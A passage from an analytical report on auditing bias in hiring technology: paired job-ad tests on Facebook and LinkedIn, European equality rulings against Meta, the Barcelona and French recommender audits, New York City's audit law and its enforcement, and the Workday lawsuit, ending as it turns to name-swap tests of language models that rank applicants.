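No such study appears to have followed by early December 2026. In March, a contributor to Inman (2026) was still comparing impressions on a single account after one week. Meanwhile, PPC Land (2026) reported that month that LinkedIn had rebuilt the feed around large language models. In November, according to Hutchinson's *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (2026), LinkedIn described a new model for recommending posts by people a member does not follow. A controlled test now would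 show how the new feed treats women, but it could not determine what happened to the women who switched in 2025.

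## Paired job advertisements

The women who switched their LinkedIn profiles to male could only compare their reach in different weeks. Anyone can run a better experiment by buying two advertisements, starting them at the same time and comparing the platform's figures on who saw each. Auditors have done this mostly on Facebook, and at least once on LinkedIn.

### How the platform picks the viewers

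An employer who buys a job advertisement chooses an audience, such as adults in North Carolina, and sets a budget. It also picks an objective, such as clicks or the largest possible number of viewers. The platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time one of those people opens the site, the platform holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which Meta picks the winner:

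$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Advertisers usually set a budget, and Meta's software sets the bid for each user.

Suppose an employer bids 10 on an ad for a driving job, the ad's quality score is 0.05, and a shoe shop's ad is worth 0.23 for every user. For a man with a predicted 2% chance of clicking, the job ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25, so he sees the job. For a woman with a predicted 1% chance, it is worth 0.15, so she sees the shoes, even though the employer did not target the ad at men. LinkedIn also runs an auction that takes into account how well it expects each ad to perform.

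Job ads work differently from unpaid recommendations. A recommender ranks vacancies against one another, often for someone who has come to look at jobs, and employers don't pay for placement. A job ad competes with ads for things like shoes and holidays, and it can reach people who aren't looking for work. It can also reach fewer women simply because other advertisers pay more to reach women. The advertiser gets a report on who saw the ad, but nobody outside the platform gets one for recommendations.

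### Why the auditors run two ads at once

In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver. Facebook delivered them unevenly by gender and race, although the target audience was balanced. But Facebook could argue that it showed each job to the people most likely to be qualified, and US law allows employers to prefer qualified people.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, controlled for qualifications by advertising two jobs that have the same requirements but currently employ different proportions of men and women. If the platform selects viewers only by qualifications, both ads should reach the same share of women. If it has learned from past clicks or hiring to associate one employer's jobs with men, the shares will differ.

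The two ads run at the same time and target the same people, so conditions that affect both equally cancel out. Suppose 10,000 men and 6,000 women from the audience are online that day, and a job ad wins 5% of its auctions for men but 3% for women because shops bid more to reach women. Each ad then reaches 500 men and 180 women, so women are 26% of the viewers of both. An auditor with only one ad might attribute that 26% to the platform's predictions. With two, she would see no difference between them and would not draw that conclusion. If the platform also predicted that women would like the second job more, and that ad won 4.5% of its auctions for women, it would reach 270 women, or 35% of its viewers. The gap of nearly nine points between the two ads would come from the platform's predictions.

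The method tests for stereotyping between jobs, but because it cancels any skew the two ads share, it can miss one gender being shown fewer job ads overall. In the first case, both jobs reach far fewer women than men, and the pair passes. A platform that showed every job ad mostly to men would also pass, as long as it treated the two ads alike.

Comparing paired ads also doesn't show whether the platform's predictions are accurate. If women click more on one of the two ads, showing it to them more often would pass an outcome test. Imana and colleagues reject this justification because willingness to click is not a qualification.

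### Drivers, engineers and sales staff

The researchers chose three pairs:

| Job | Employer or trade with more men | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: more than half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: women hold 35% of technical jobs |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of sales jobs in jewellery shops |

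The driving jobs are the closest match. The engineering and sales pairs control for qualifications less tightly, because an engineer at a chip designer may need different skills from one at a streaming service, and a car dealer may want sales staff who know cars. The evidence on current staff is also uneven, because the Domino's figure comes from a British gender pay report, while the ads ran in North Carolina.

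All the ads ran in February 2021 with gender-neutral wording and pictures, and each linked to a real vacancy. The researchers ran each ad for at most a day and spent up to $50 on it. They set the ads on both platforms to reach people likely to respond, which is what an employer seeking applicants would probably choose, and they repeated each pair with three audiences.

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad. LinkedIn does not, but it reports viewers by county. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter file, using only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half. They counted viewers in the first half as men and viewers in the second as women, and swapped the halves for some audiences. They uploaded 790,000 to 955,000 names for each audience, and LinkedIn matched about 12% of them to members, or roughly 100,000 people. The counties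 also differ in other ways, but those differences affect both ads in a pair and cancel out.

To decide whether two ads reached different shares of women, the researchers calculated

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of women among the impressions of each ad, $\hat{s}$ is the share for both ads together, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of impressions. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise by chance only 5% of the time if the true shares were equal. In one LinkedIn trial, women received 232 of the 426 Instacart impressions whose gender the researchers could infer, and 233 of the 474 for Domino's. The shares are 54.5% and 49.2%, and Z is 1.59, so the difference is not significant.

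On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant difference. The Domino's ad went to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad went to a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. For the sales jobs, Z was at least 11. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth was barely significant.

The researchers ran the Facebook ads again with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. In the earlier trials, the advertiser had asked for people likely to respond, so Facebook could attribute the gaps to men and women responding to different jobs. With the new objective, the gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for each job. An employer's choice of objective can therefore make the skew worse, but Facebook's system produces some of it whatever the employer chooses. It is unsettled whether US law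 would hold the platform responsible, and Imana and colleagues take no position.

### How small a gap the LinkedIn test could detect

The LinkedIn result rests on 18 small ads. For one of the three audiences, the researchers published the counts, from which we can work out how large a gap had to be before the test would call it significant:

| Pair | Women among viewers, employer or trade with more men | Women among viewers, employer or trade with more women | Gap in points | Gap needed for significance |
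|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart | 49.2% | 54.5% | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Nvidia and Netflix | 52.7% | 53.1% | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Leith and Reeds | 52.5% | 46.4% | −6.1 | 7.6 |

Even a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 9 to 11 points for a single trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If LinkedIn really favoured women for Instacart by five points, about 11 women would see that ad for every ten who saw the Domino's ad, and most single trials would miss the gap. The researchers tested each trial separately, but combining three trials of this size would lower the detectable gap to about five or six points.

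The measurement makes the test even less sensitive in two ways. The formula treats every impression as a separate person, but the same member may see an ad more than once, and only LinkedIn knows how often that happened. If everybody saw it twice, the 6.5 points needed for the driver ads would rise to about nine. LinkedIn also withholds the figures for any county with fewer than three viewers, which left 31% to 44% of the impressions in the published counts without a gender.

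The researchers gave LinkedIn only first and last names to match. If the list included a James Smith from a men's county, LinkedIn could have shown the ad to a different James Smith who lives in a women's county, and the researchers would have counted him as a woman. If they miscounted one viewer in ten this way, they would measure a true gap of ten points as eight.

The difference between Facebook and LinkedIn is smaller than it appears from the Z values, because Z grows with the number of impressions. Some ads in the study received several thousand impressions, while the LinkedIn ads in the published counts received between 454 and 907. With 5,000 impressions per ad, an 11-point gap gives a Z of 11. The same gap in LinkedIn's sales trial would have given a Z of about 2.8. Still, if LinkedIn had an 11-point gap, at least one of its three trials would very probably have detected it, so the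 platforms did differ, at least in those weeks and for those jobs.

The one significant LinkedIn result, for the sales jobs, is weak evidence because nine tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. The researchers also contradict themselves about its direction. They describe it as the opposite of what they expected, but then say that more women saw the Reeds ad, which is what they expected.

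The audit is good evidence that LinkedIn did not deliver these job ads along gender stereotypes on anything like Facebook's scale in February 2021, but weak evidence that its delivery was even. It covers only gender and only image ads in the feed, and it leaves out campaigns that target people by profession, which many employers on LinkedIn presumably run. Venkatadri and Mislove had earlier found that advertisers on LinkedIn can combine permitted targeting options to reach an audience that leans heavily towards one gender or age group. A paired test with a balanced audience cannot detect that skew, because it would come from the employer's choices.

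Nobody appears to have repeated the test on LinkedIn since the 2021 study, although its advertising cost less than $5,000 in total. Later paired audits have focused on Meta.

### What Meta changed in the United States

The first dispute was about whom employers could choose to target. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as gender and race. Facebook took two and a half years to remove the option, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021). The removal did not address ad delivery, which is the stage that the paired ads test.

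In June 2022, Meta settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. Meta agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads, and build a new delivery system, the Variance Reduction System. A court was to oversee its compliance until 27 June 2026. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

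Meta's system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For example, men and women in a job ad's target audience might each receive half of all ad impressions on Meta, while men receive 70% of the impressions for that ad. The variance is then 20%, the share of the ad's impressions that would have to move from men to women. The system raises or lowers bids for different users to reduce the variance. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a gender variance of 10% or less, but job ads have no such legal target.

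This measure can detect the general shortfall that a pair of ads would miss, but it counts impressions rather than people. Suppose 700 men and 300 women each see an ad once. If the platform showed the ad to the same 300 women until they accounted for 700 impressions, the variance would fall to zero, but no more women would have seen the ad. The platform could also balance the figures by showing the ad to fewer men, which would help nobody.

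Imana and colleagues (2025) ran the same ad with and without Meta's system. The system reduced variance but raised the cost per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers found that splitting the budget differently could reach more people in every group at lower cost, so the loss in reach comes from Meta's design and not from the goal of balance.

In December 2022, the non-profit Real Women in Trucking complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that Meta discriminates against women and older people when it decides who sees job ads, according to Gupta Wessler (2022), the law firm that filed the charge. The commission does not publish such filings, so the charge may still be pending or may have ended without public notice.

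### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, equality bodies have ruled on job ads using evidence that the campaign group Global Witness collected. The group posted real vacancies on Facebook in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. According to its report *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), it specified only that the ads go to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there, and it chose clicks as the ads' objective. Across the six countries, men made up 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic ads and women 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads, according to Ekklesia, a British news site. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw a receptionist ad were women.

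These ads were not matched pairs. More men than women have trained as mechanics, so Facebook could have been following qualifications. But a higher cost of reaching women cannot alone explain the skew, because it ran in both directions. If cost were the only cause, the receptionist ad would also have gone mostly to men.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. It treated the showing of job ads as a service under Dutch equality law, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' lawyers. The Institute held that Global Witness's results established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut. The complainants could succeed with a looser test than the 2021 study's, without having to separate qualifications from stereotypes, because Meta had to show that something legitimate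 explained the pattern.

Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* quotes the decision as stating that Meta also acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm". The Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

Meta disputed the Institute's jurisdiction, and the complainants did not win on every point. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that Facebook had shown the ads to some age groups more than others, but that the Institute found no age discrimination. The decision is not binding, though a court would have to consider it if the case went further.

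France's national rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on gender on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by two women's organisations and Global Witness. It recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta responded, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," NDTV reported.

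Meta had responded in 2023 that it does not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but the complaint concerned ads that Global Witness had not targeted by gender. Rosie Sharpe, a campaigner at the group, told Dotto it was "outrageous" that Meta had not made its American changes to ad delivery everywhere.

The Dutch reasoning about services also seems to apply to LinkedIn's job ads. But a complainant would first need results strong enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, and the 2021 figures for LinkedIn are far too weak for that.

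## Audits of hiring records

After people see a job ad or recommendation, employers and employment agencies record who applies, whom staff shortlist and, sometimes, who gets the job. Outsiders seldom see these records, but a few researchers have obtained them from public employment services, and New York City requires some employers to commission audits. Most of these audits rely on one simple metric.

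### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed records from Barcelona in which staff had shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men matched to mid-salary jobs. The ratio for women is therefore

$$\frac{7.43}{9.45} = 0.786$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning that a selection method screens out one group much more often than another. US federal agencies adopted this rule of thumb in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The rule doesn't determine whether anyone broke the law. Neither European Union nor Spanish law sets an equivalent threshold.

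A result close to 0.8 can depend on very few people. The staff shortlisted 74 of every 1,000 women, and shortlisting two more per 1,000 would have lifted the ratio above 0.8. Chance matters more in small samples. If an employer interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but a gap at least that large would arise about 65% of the time if the employer ignored gender.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or rejections. The same staff passed over 92.57% of the women and 90.55% of the men, and dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.98. The gap is two percentage points whichever outcome is counted. When few people succeed, a gap looks large as a ratio of success rates and negligible as a ratio of rejection rates, so readers need the rates as well as the ratio.

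### Seven stages in Barcelona

The Barcelona records come from Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. Its staff search for them on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The data cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages:

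1. An employer submits a vacancy with its requirements, hours and salary.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. She searches TalentClue, where the available filters include sex and age.
5. TalentClue returns the profiles that match.
6. She reads them and draws up a shortlist, without written criteria.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and decides.

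Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference is not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. The shortlists were less even:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
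| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women's share of candidates fell between matching and shortlisting in the better-paid and full-time jobs. The sharpest drop was in real estate and architecture, where women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. A matched woman there was slightly less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In 15 of the 20 sectors, women's share did not change significantly, and in healthcare it rose by 4.9 points.

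The average minimum salary was €16,492 for jobs matched to women and €17,639 for jobs matched to men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors, so the gap isn't just a result of women working in lower-paid fields.

Galdón-Clavell argues that equal hiring outcomes concealed unequal treatment earlier in the process. That may be right, but the evidence for equal hiring is the weakest in the audit. Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what employers decide after they receive a shortlist, so the 49.8% figure comes from incomplete records.

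### What the agency never recorded

Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search terms or filters that analysts used, the candidates a search left out, or the reasons for choosing one profile over another. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The data also contain nothing about candidates' skills or work experience.

A low ratio could therefore mean that TalentClue ranked women lower, that an analyst filtered by sex or preferred men's profiles, or that the men had more relevant experience. The records can't show which of these causes applied, and Galdón-Clavell does not claim that they can.

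Education illustrates how much an unmeasured difference between women and men can matter. Candidates with higher qualifications reached the shortlist about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were about 60% of people with higher qualifications and 37% of those with a secondary certificate. If the two education groups were the same size and analysts shortlisted 6% of the more educated candidates and 10% of the others, regardless of gender, the overall rate would be 7.5% for women and 8.4% for men, a ratio of 0.89. Education alone could account for perhaps half of the gap in mid-salary jobs, without any preference for men.

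Candidates' own preferences may help explain the gap in full-time jobs, although Galdón-Clavell rules them out because analysts choose whom to match. Candidates can state their preferred hours in their profiles, and one of the audit's charts refers to the role a person "applied to", which suggests that some chose roles themselves.

The audit found nobody aged 55 or over at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Discrimination by analysts or employers is an unlikely explanation, because the group is already missing before anyone searches. Some older people must have registered with a public employment service in five years, so a fault in the data seems more likely, such as a cleaning rule that deleted them. Galdón-Clavell lists this as a possibility.

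The published counts give further reason for caution. If 24% of the 497,000 entries lack gender, about 378,000 have it, yet the audit reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women. It also lists 242 candidates from outside the European Union and reports that 0.077% of them went forward to employers, but even one person out of 242 would be 0.41%.

The results for small groups are even weaker. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the entries for non-binary candidates (ten of 285), against 11.89% for men. No non-binary candidate went forward to an employer, but only one or two would have at the rate for Spanish candidates, so this is weak evidence of a disparity. The significance tests also treat every entry as independent, although one person can have entries for many vacancies.

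The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates also fell for both men and women, from about 18% of entries overall to about 9%, which would by itself have halved the gap. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, women's rate rose from about 0.69 of men's to about 0.87, so the gap also shrank in relative terms. The 2017 figures cover only the last four months of that year.

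Galdón-Clavell concludes from this change that yearly audits are not enough and that organisations should monitor fairness continuously, with support from independent evaluators. The conclusion is reasonable, but Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas, which sells audits. An earlier paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), describes Eticas's software for complying with New York's audit law. The European Union funded the Barcelona work.

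### A French recommender that learned from hires

An older study, *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023), audited MUSE, a recommender built with the French public employment service. It had the recommender's output and detailed information about each job seeker, both of which the Barcelona study lacked. The agency was not using MUSE to issue recommendations, and the data end in mid-2022.

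MUSE was trained on 241,715 past hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. Its builders chose hires because a hire indicates that both the job seeker and the employer wanted the match. For each person, the system retrieves 1,000 vacancies and ranks them by the predicted chance of a hire. Its inputs include work history, the text of the CV and the number of children, but not gender.

To compare men and women who wanted similar jobs, the researchers used the model

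$$Y = \mu_0(Z) + \tau G + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is a feature of the top recommended job, such as its wage, and $Z$ stands for the person's search criteria and qualifications. $G$ is 1 for women and 0 for men. The term $\mu_0(Z)$ is the average for men with the same criteria, $\varepsilon$ is random variation, and $\tau$ is the gap that remains for women. To estimate it, the researchers predicted both the job's features and the person's gender from $Z$, then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were related. They left out people whose gender was almost certain from their criteria, because such people have hardly any counterparts of the other gender.

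| Top recommended job, women compared with men | All job seekers | Those with counterparts | Same criteria and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 2.3% lower | 1.6% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 2.0 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Share with permanent contracts | 4.0 points lower | 3.4 points lower | 1.4 points lower |
| Share in male-dominated occupations | 41.1 points lower | 21.9 points lower | 3.3 points lower |
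| Distance from home | 0.47 km shorter | 0.23 km shorter | 0.40 km longer |

Every gap in the last column is statistically significant. Bied and colleagues say that criteria and qualifications leave 17% of the wage gap unexplained, but they divide the 0.4% gap, which applies to only some job seekers, by the 2.3% gap for all of them. Among the job seekers to whom the 0.4% applies, a quarter of the wage gap is unexplained.

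The interpretation of the last column depends on what one thinks of the controls, which include job seekers' desired wage. If a woman asks for less because she expects employers to offer her less, her lower recommendation is counted as her own preference. The 0.4% is therefore the gap that remains after taking men's and women's stated preferences as given.

Bied and colleagues also compared the recommendations with the jobs people actually took. Among job seekers who found work, women took jobs that paid 1.0% less than those of men with the same criteria, while the jobs MUSE recommended to women paid 0.5% less. Women's new jobs were in male-dominated occupations 14.1 percentage points less often than men's, while the gap in recommendations was 5.8 points. MUSE therefore reproduced part of the existing gaps without widening them. Not widening the gaps is a modest standard for a system trained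 on the same kinds of hires, but a company could reasonably want to know whether its system meets it.

The researchers then tried to remove gender from MUSE's internal description of each job seeker. They trained a second model to predict gender from that description and penalised MUSE when the predictions were accurate. With the strongest penalty, the second model was right 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Among hired job seekers, the wage gap before controls fell from 1.2% to 0.1%.

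Making MUSE gender-blind lowered its accuracy slightly more for women than for men. The share of cases in which its top 20 recommendations included the job a person later got fell from 36.6% to 34.8% for women and from 33.3% to 32.0% for men. But this measure counts a recommendation as correct only if the person actually took that job, so a better-paid job that a woman would gladly have accepted would count as a mistake. Finding out whether the gender-blind version served women worse would require a live trial.

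### New York City's audit law

Barcelona Activa and the French agency cooperated with researchers voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

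For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that comparing scores at the median can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply and 25 of each score above the median, but the ten highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer who interviews only the top ten meets no women. Filippi and colleagues work at Holistic AI, a firm that audits such tools.

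New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An employer who gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight falls outside the law. The city's rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a recruiter who searches LinkedIn for members who haven't applied needs no audit of that search.

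*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers judge for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them. Researchers counted only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from about 5%. The other 95% may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that the law didn't cover their tool, and nobody outside the companies can tell which.

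Of the audits that Wright and colleagues found, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.8, according to Galdón-Clavell. This is weak evidence that the tools treat groups evenly. The law does not require a passing ratio, but an employer who gets a bad result has good reason to drop the tool, or decide that the law never applied, rather than publish it.

Gerchick and colleagues later analysed the 116 audits they could find that had been published by early November 2024. They had trouble locating the documents and extracting the numbers. Galdón-Clavell quotes them as calling the audits "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

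Part of the incompleteness comes from the law itself. The required ratios do not cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would exclude the non-binary candidates in Barcelona. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. An auditor who examines only the tool would miss, for example, recruiters ignoring women it recommended.

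Pooling different jobs can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tool screens 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. It passes 40 Black and 20 white applicants for warehouse work, and 10 Black and 30 white applicants for analyst posts. If an auditor pools the jobs, 50 of 200 applicants pass in each group, a ratio of 1.0. For the analyst posts alone, the Black pass rate is 0.33 times the white rate. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study on tools that pass bias audits yet discriminate by race and role.

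Auditors under New York City's law calculate how often a tool selects people or scores them highly. The gaps in the Barcelona system were in shortlisting, before any employer had hired anyone. Galdón-Clavell is therefore wrong to infer from men's and women's similar hiring rates that such an audit would have cleared the system.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of New York City's Local Law 144 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department. One test caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

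Even a working hotline would be a poor way to enforce this law. Applicants usually learn that an employer uses a tool from the notice the employer must provide, so those who never receive the notice have the most reason to complain but are the least likely to know it.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 had made some effort to comply, and the review could not show how many other companies had failed to publish a required audit.

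The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and promised clearer instructions, staff training and closer review of published audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint. It will therefore remain hard to tell why most employers have not published audits, the largest gap that Wright and colleagues found.

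The department may now be more active. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It describes Levine's early priorities as pricing, subscriptions, algorithmic decisions in general and worker protection.

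### The European deadline and the Workday case

The European Union's AI Act covers more of the hiring process than New York's law. It classifies systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible and monitor the systems after sale. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

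The provider has the monitoring duty, but the customer holds much of the evidence. In a case like Barcelona's, TalentClue's vendor would have to monitor how its product performs, but the agency holds the shortlists. The agency also can't see how the product ranks people. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public bodies demand access to documentation, test results and data before they buy such a system.

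In the United States, audits that use impact ratios matter in court because of Title VII's limits on neutral-looking criteria, known as disparate impact law. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to make such cases a low priority, but the statute has not changed, so applicants can still sue.

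The leading example is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, so the maker of a hiring tool may be liable even if it is not the employer. In June 2026, a ruling also let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

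In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that the classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers, and that it made none of the decisions.

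The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that different companies built them and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. If so, a single impact ratio for all customers would be hard to interpret, for the same reason that pooling warehouse and analyst jobs is misleading.

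Membership in the age group is also hard to prove from applicants' records. A person must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened her, but an applicant cannot tell from a rejection email whether the software scored her first. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined.

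## Controlled tests of language models that rank applicants

An applicant who suspects that Workday's software rejected her cannot rerun it with a different name on her résumé, but researchers can run that test on the language models that hiring tools now use. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and can read a résumé, judge it against a job and write about it. When auditors searched Monster and CareerBuilder in 2018, and when LinkedIn first balanced its recruiter search, hiring tools mostly compared titles and skills and predicted clicks or replies. A language model also responds to phrasing and tone, and to the applicant's name if the tool includes it in the input.

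### Where LinkedIn uses language models

In LinkedIn's job and people searches, a small language model re-scores the retrieved results. The job version, Semantic Job Search, lets members describe the job they want in their own words. LinkedIn trained its 0.6-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 7 billion parameters, according to *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025).

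LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant turns a job description and the recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, finds matching profiles and helps write the messages, according to ERE Weekly, a recruiting newsletter. LinkedIn began a pilot with a few customers in October 2024 and offered it to all Recruiter customers as an add-on in September 2025. According to company figures reported by Computer Weekly, it saves four hours per role and cuts the number of profiles that recruiters review by 62%. At that rate, a recruiter who used to review 50 profiles now reviews 19, and only the software assesses the other 31.

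LinkedIn's public statements about bias in these tools are general. When Hiring Assistant launched, Erran Berger, its lead product engineer, told HR Dive that the company wanted to be sure it was "launching unbiased models". LinkedIn's AI principles promise benefits for all members without "causing or amplifying unfair bias", and Osoba and colleagues cite this promise as their reason for measuring gaps by race. They rejected one method partly because engineers would have to recalibrate it for each of a growing number and variety of AI systems. They published results for two ranking systems but did not identify either as Hiring Assistant, so outsiders apparently have no figures for the product that relies most on a language model.

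### From score to shortlist

In the usual laboratory test, researchers copy a résumé, change only the name or another sign of identity, and ask a model to judge each copy for the same job. Zhang and Kuhn used the same method with test profiles on Chinese job boards, but laboratory researchers give the résumés directly to the model, so they can make hundreds of thousands of comparisons without involving recruiters. They then measure how much the candidate's score and rank change, and whether the candidate joins or drops off the shortlist.

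A tiny change in the first can be decisive for the last. Suppose a model scores 100 accountants between 0 and 1, and the recruiter reads only the top ten. This is how one applicant fares under two names:

| Place | Scores with her first name as Claire | Scores with her first name as Keisha |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| 10 | **0.684 (the applicant)** | 0.683 |
| 11 | 0.683 | 0.682 |
| 12 | 0.682 | **0.681 (the applicant)** |

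Her score falls by 0.003, which puts her in 12th place and off the shortlist. The same drop would not change the outcome for someone in third place who is well ahead of fourth, or for someone in 40th.

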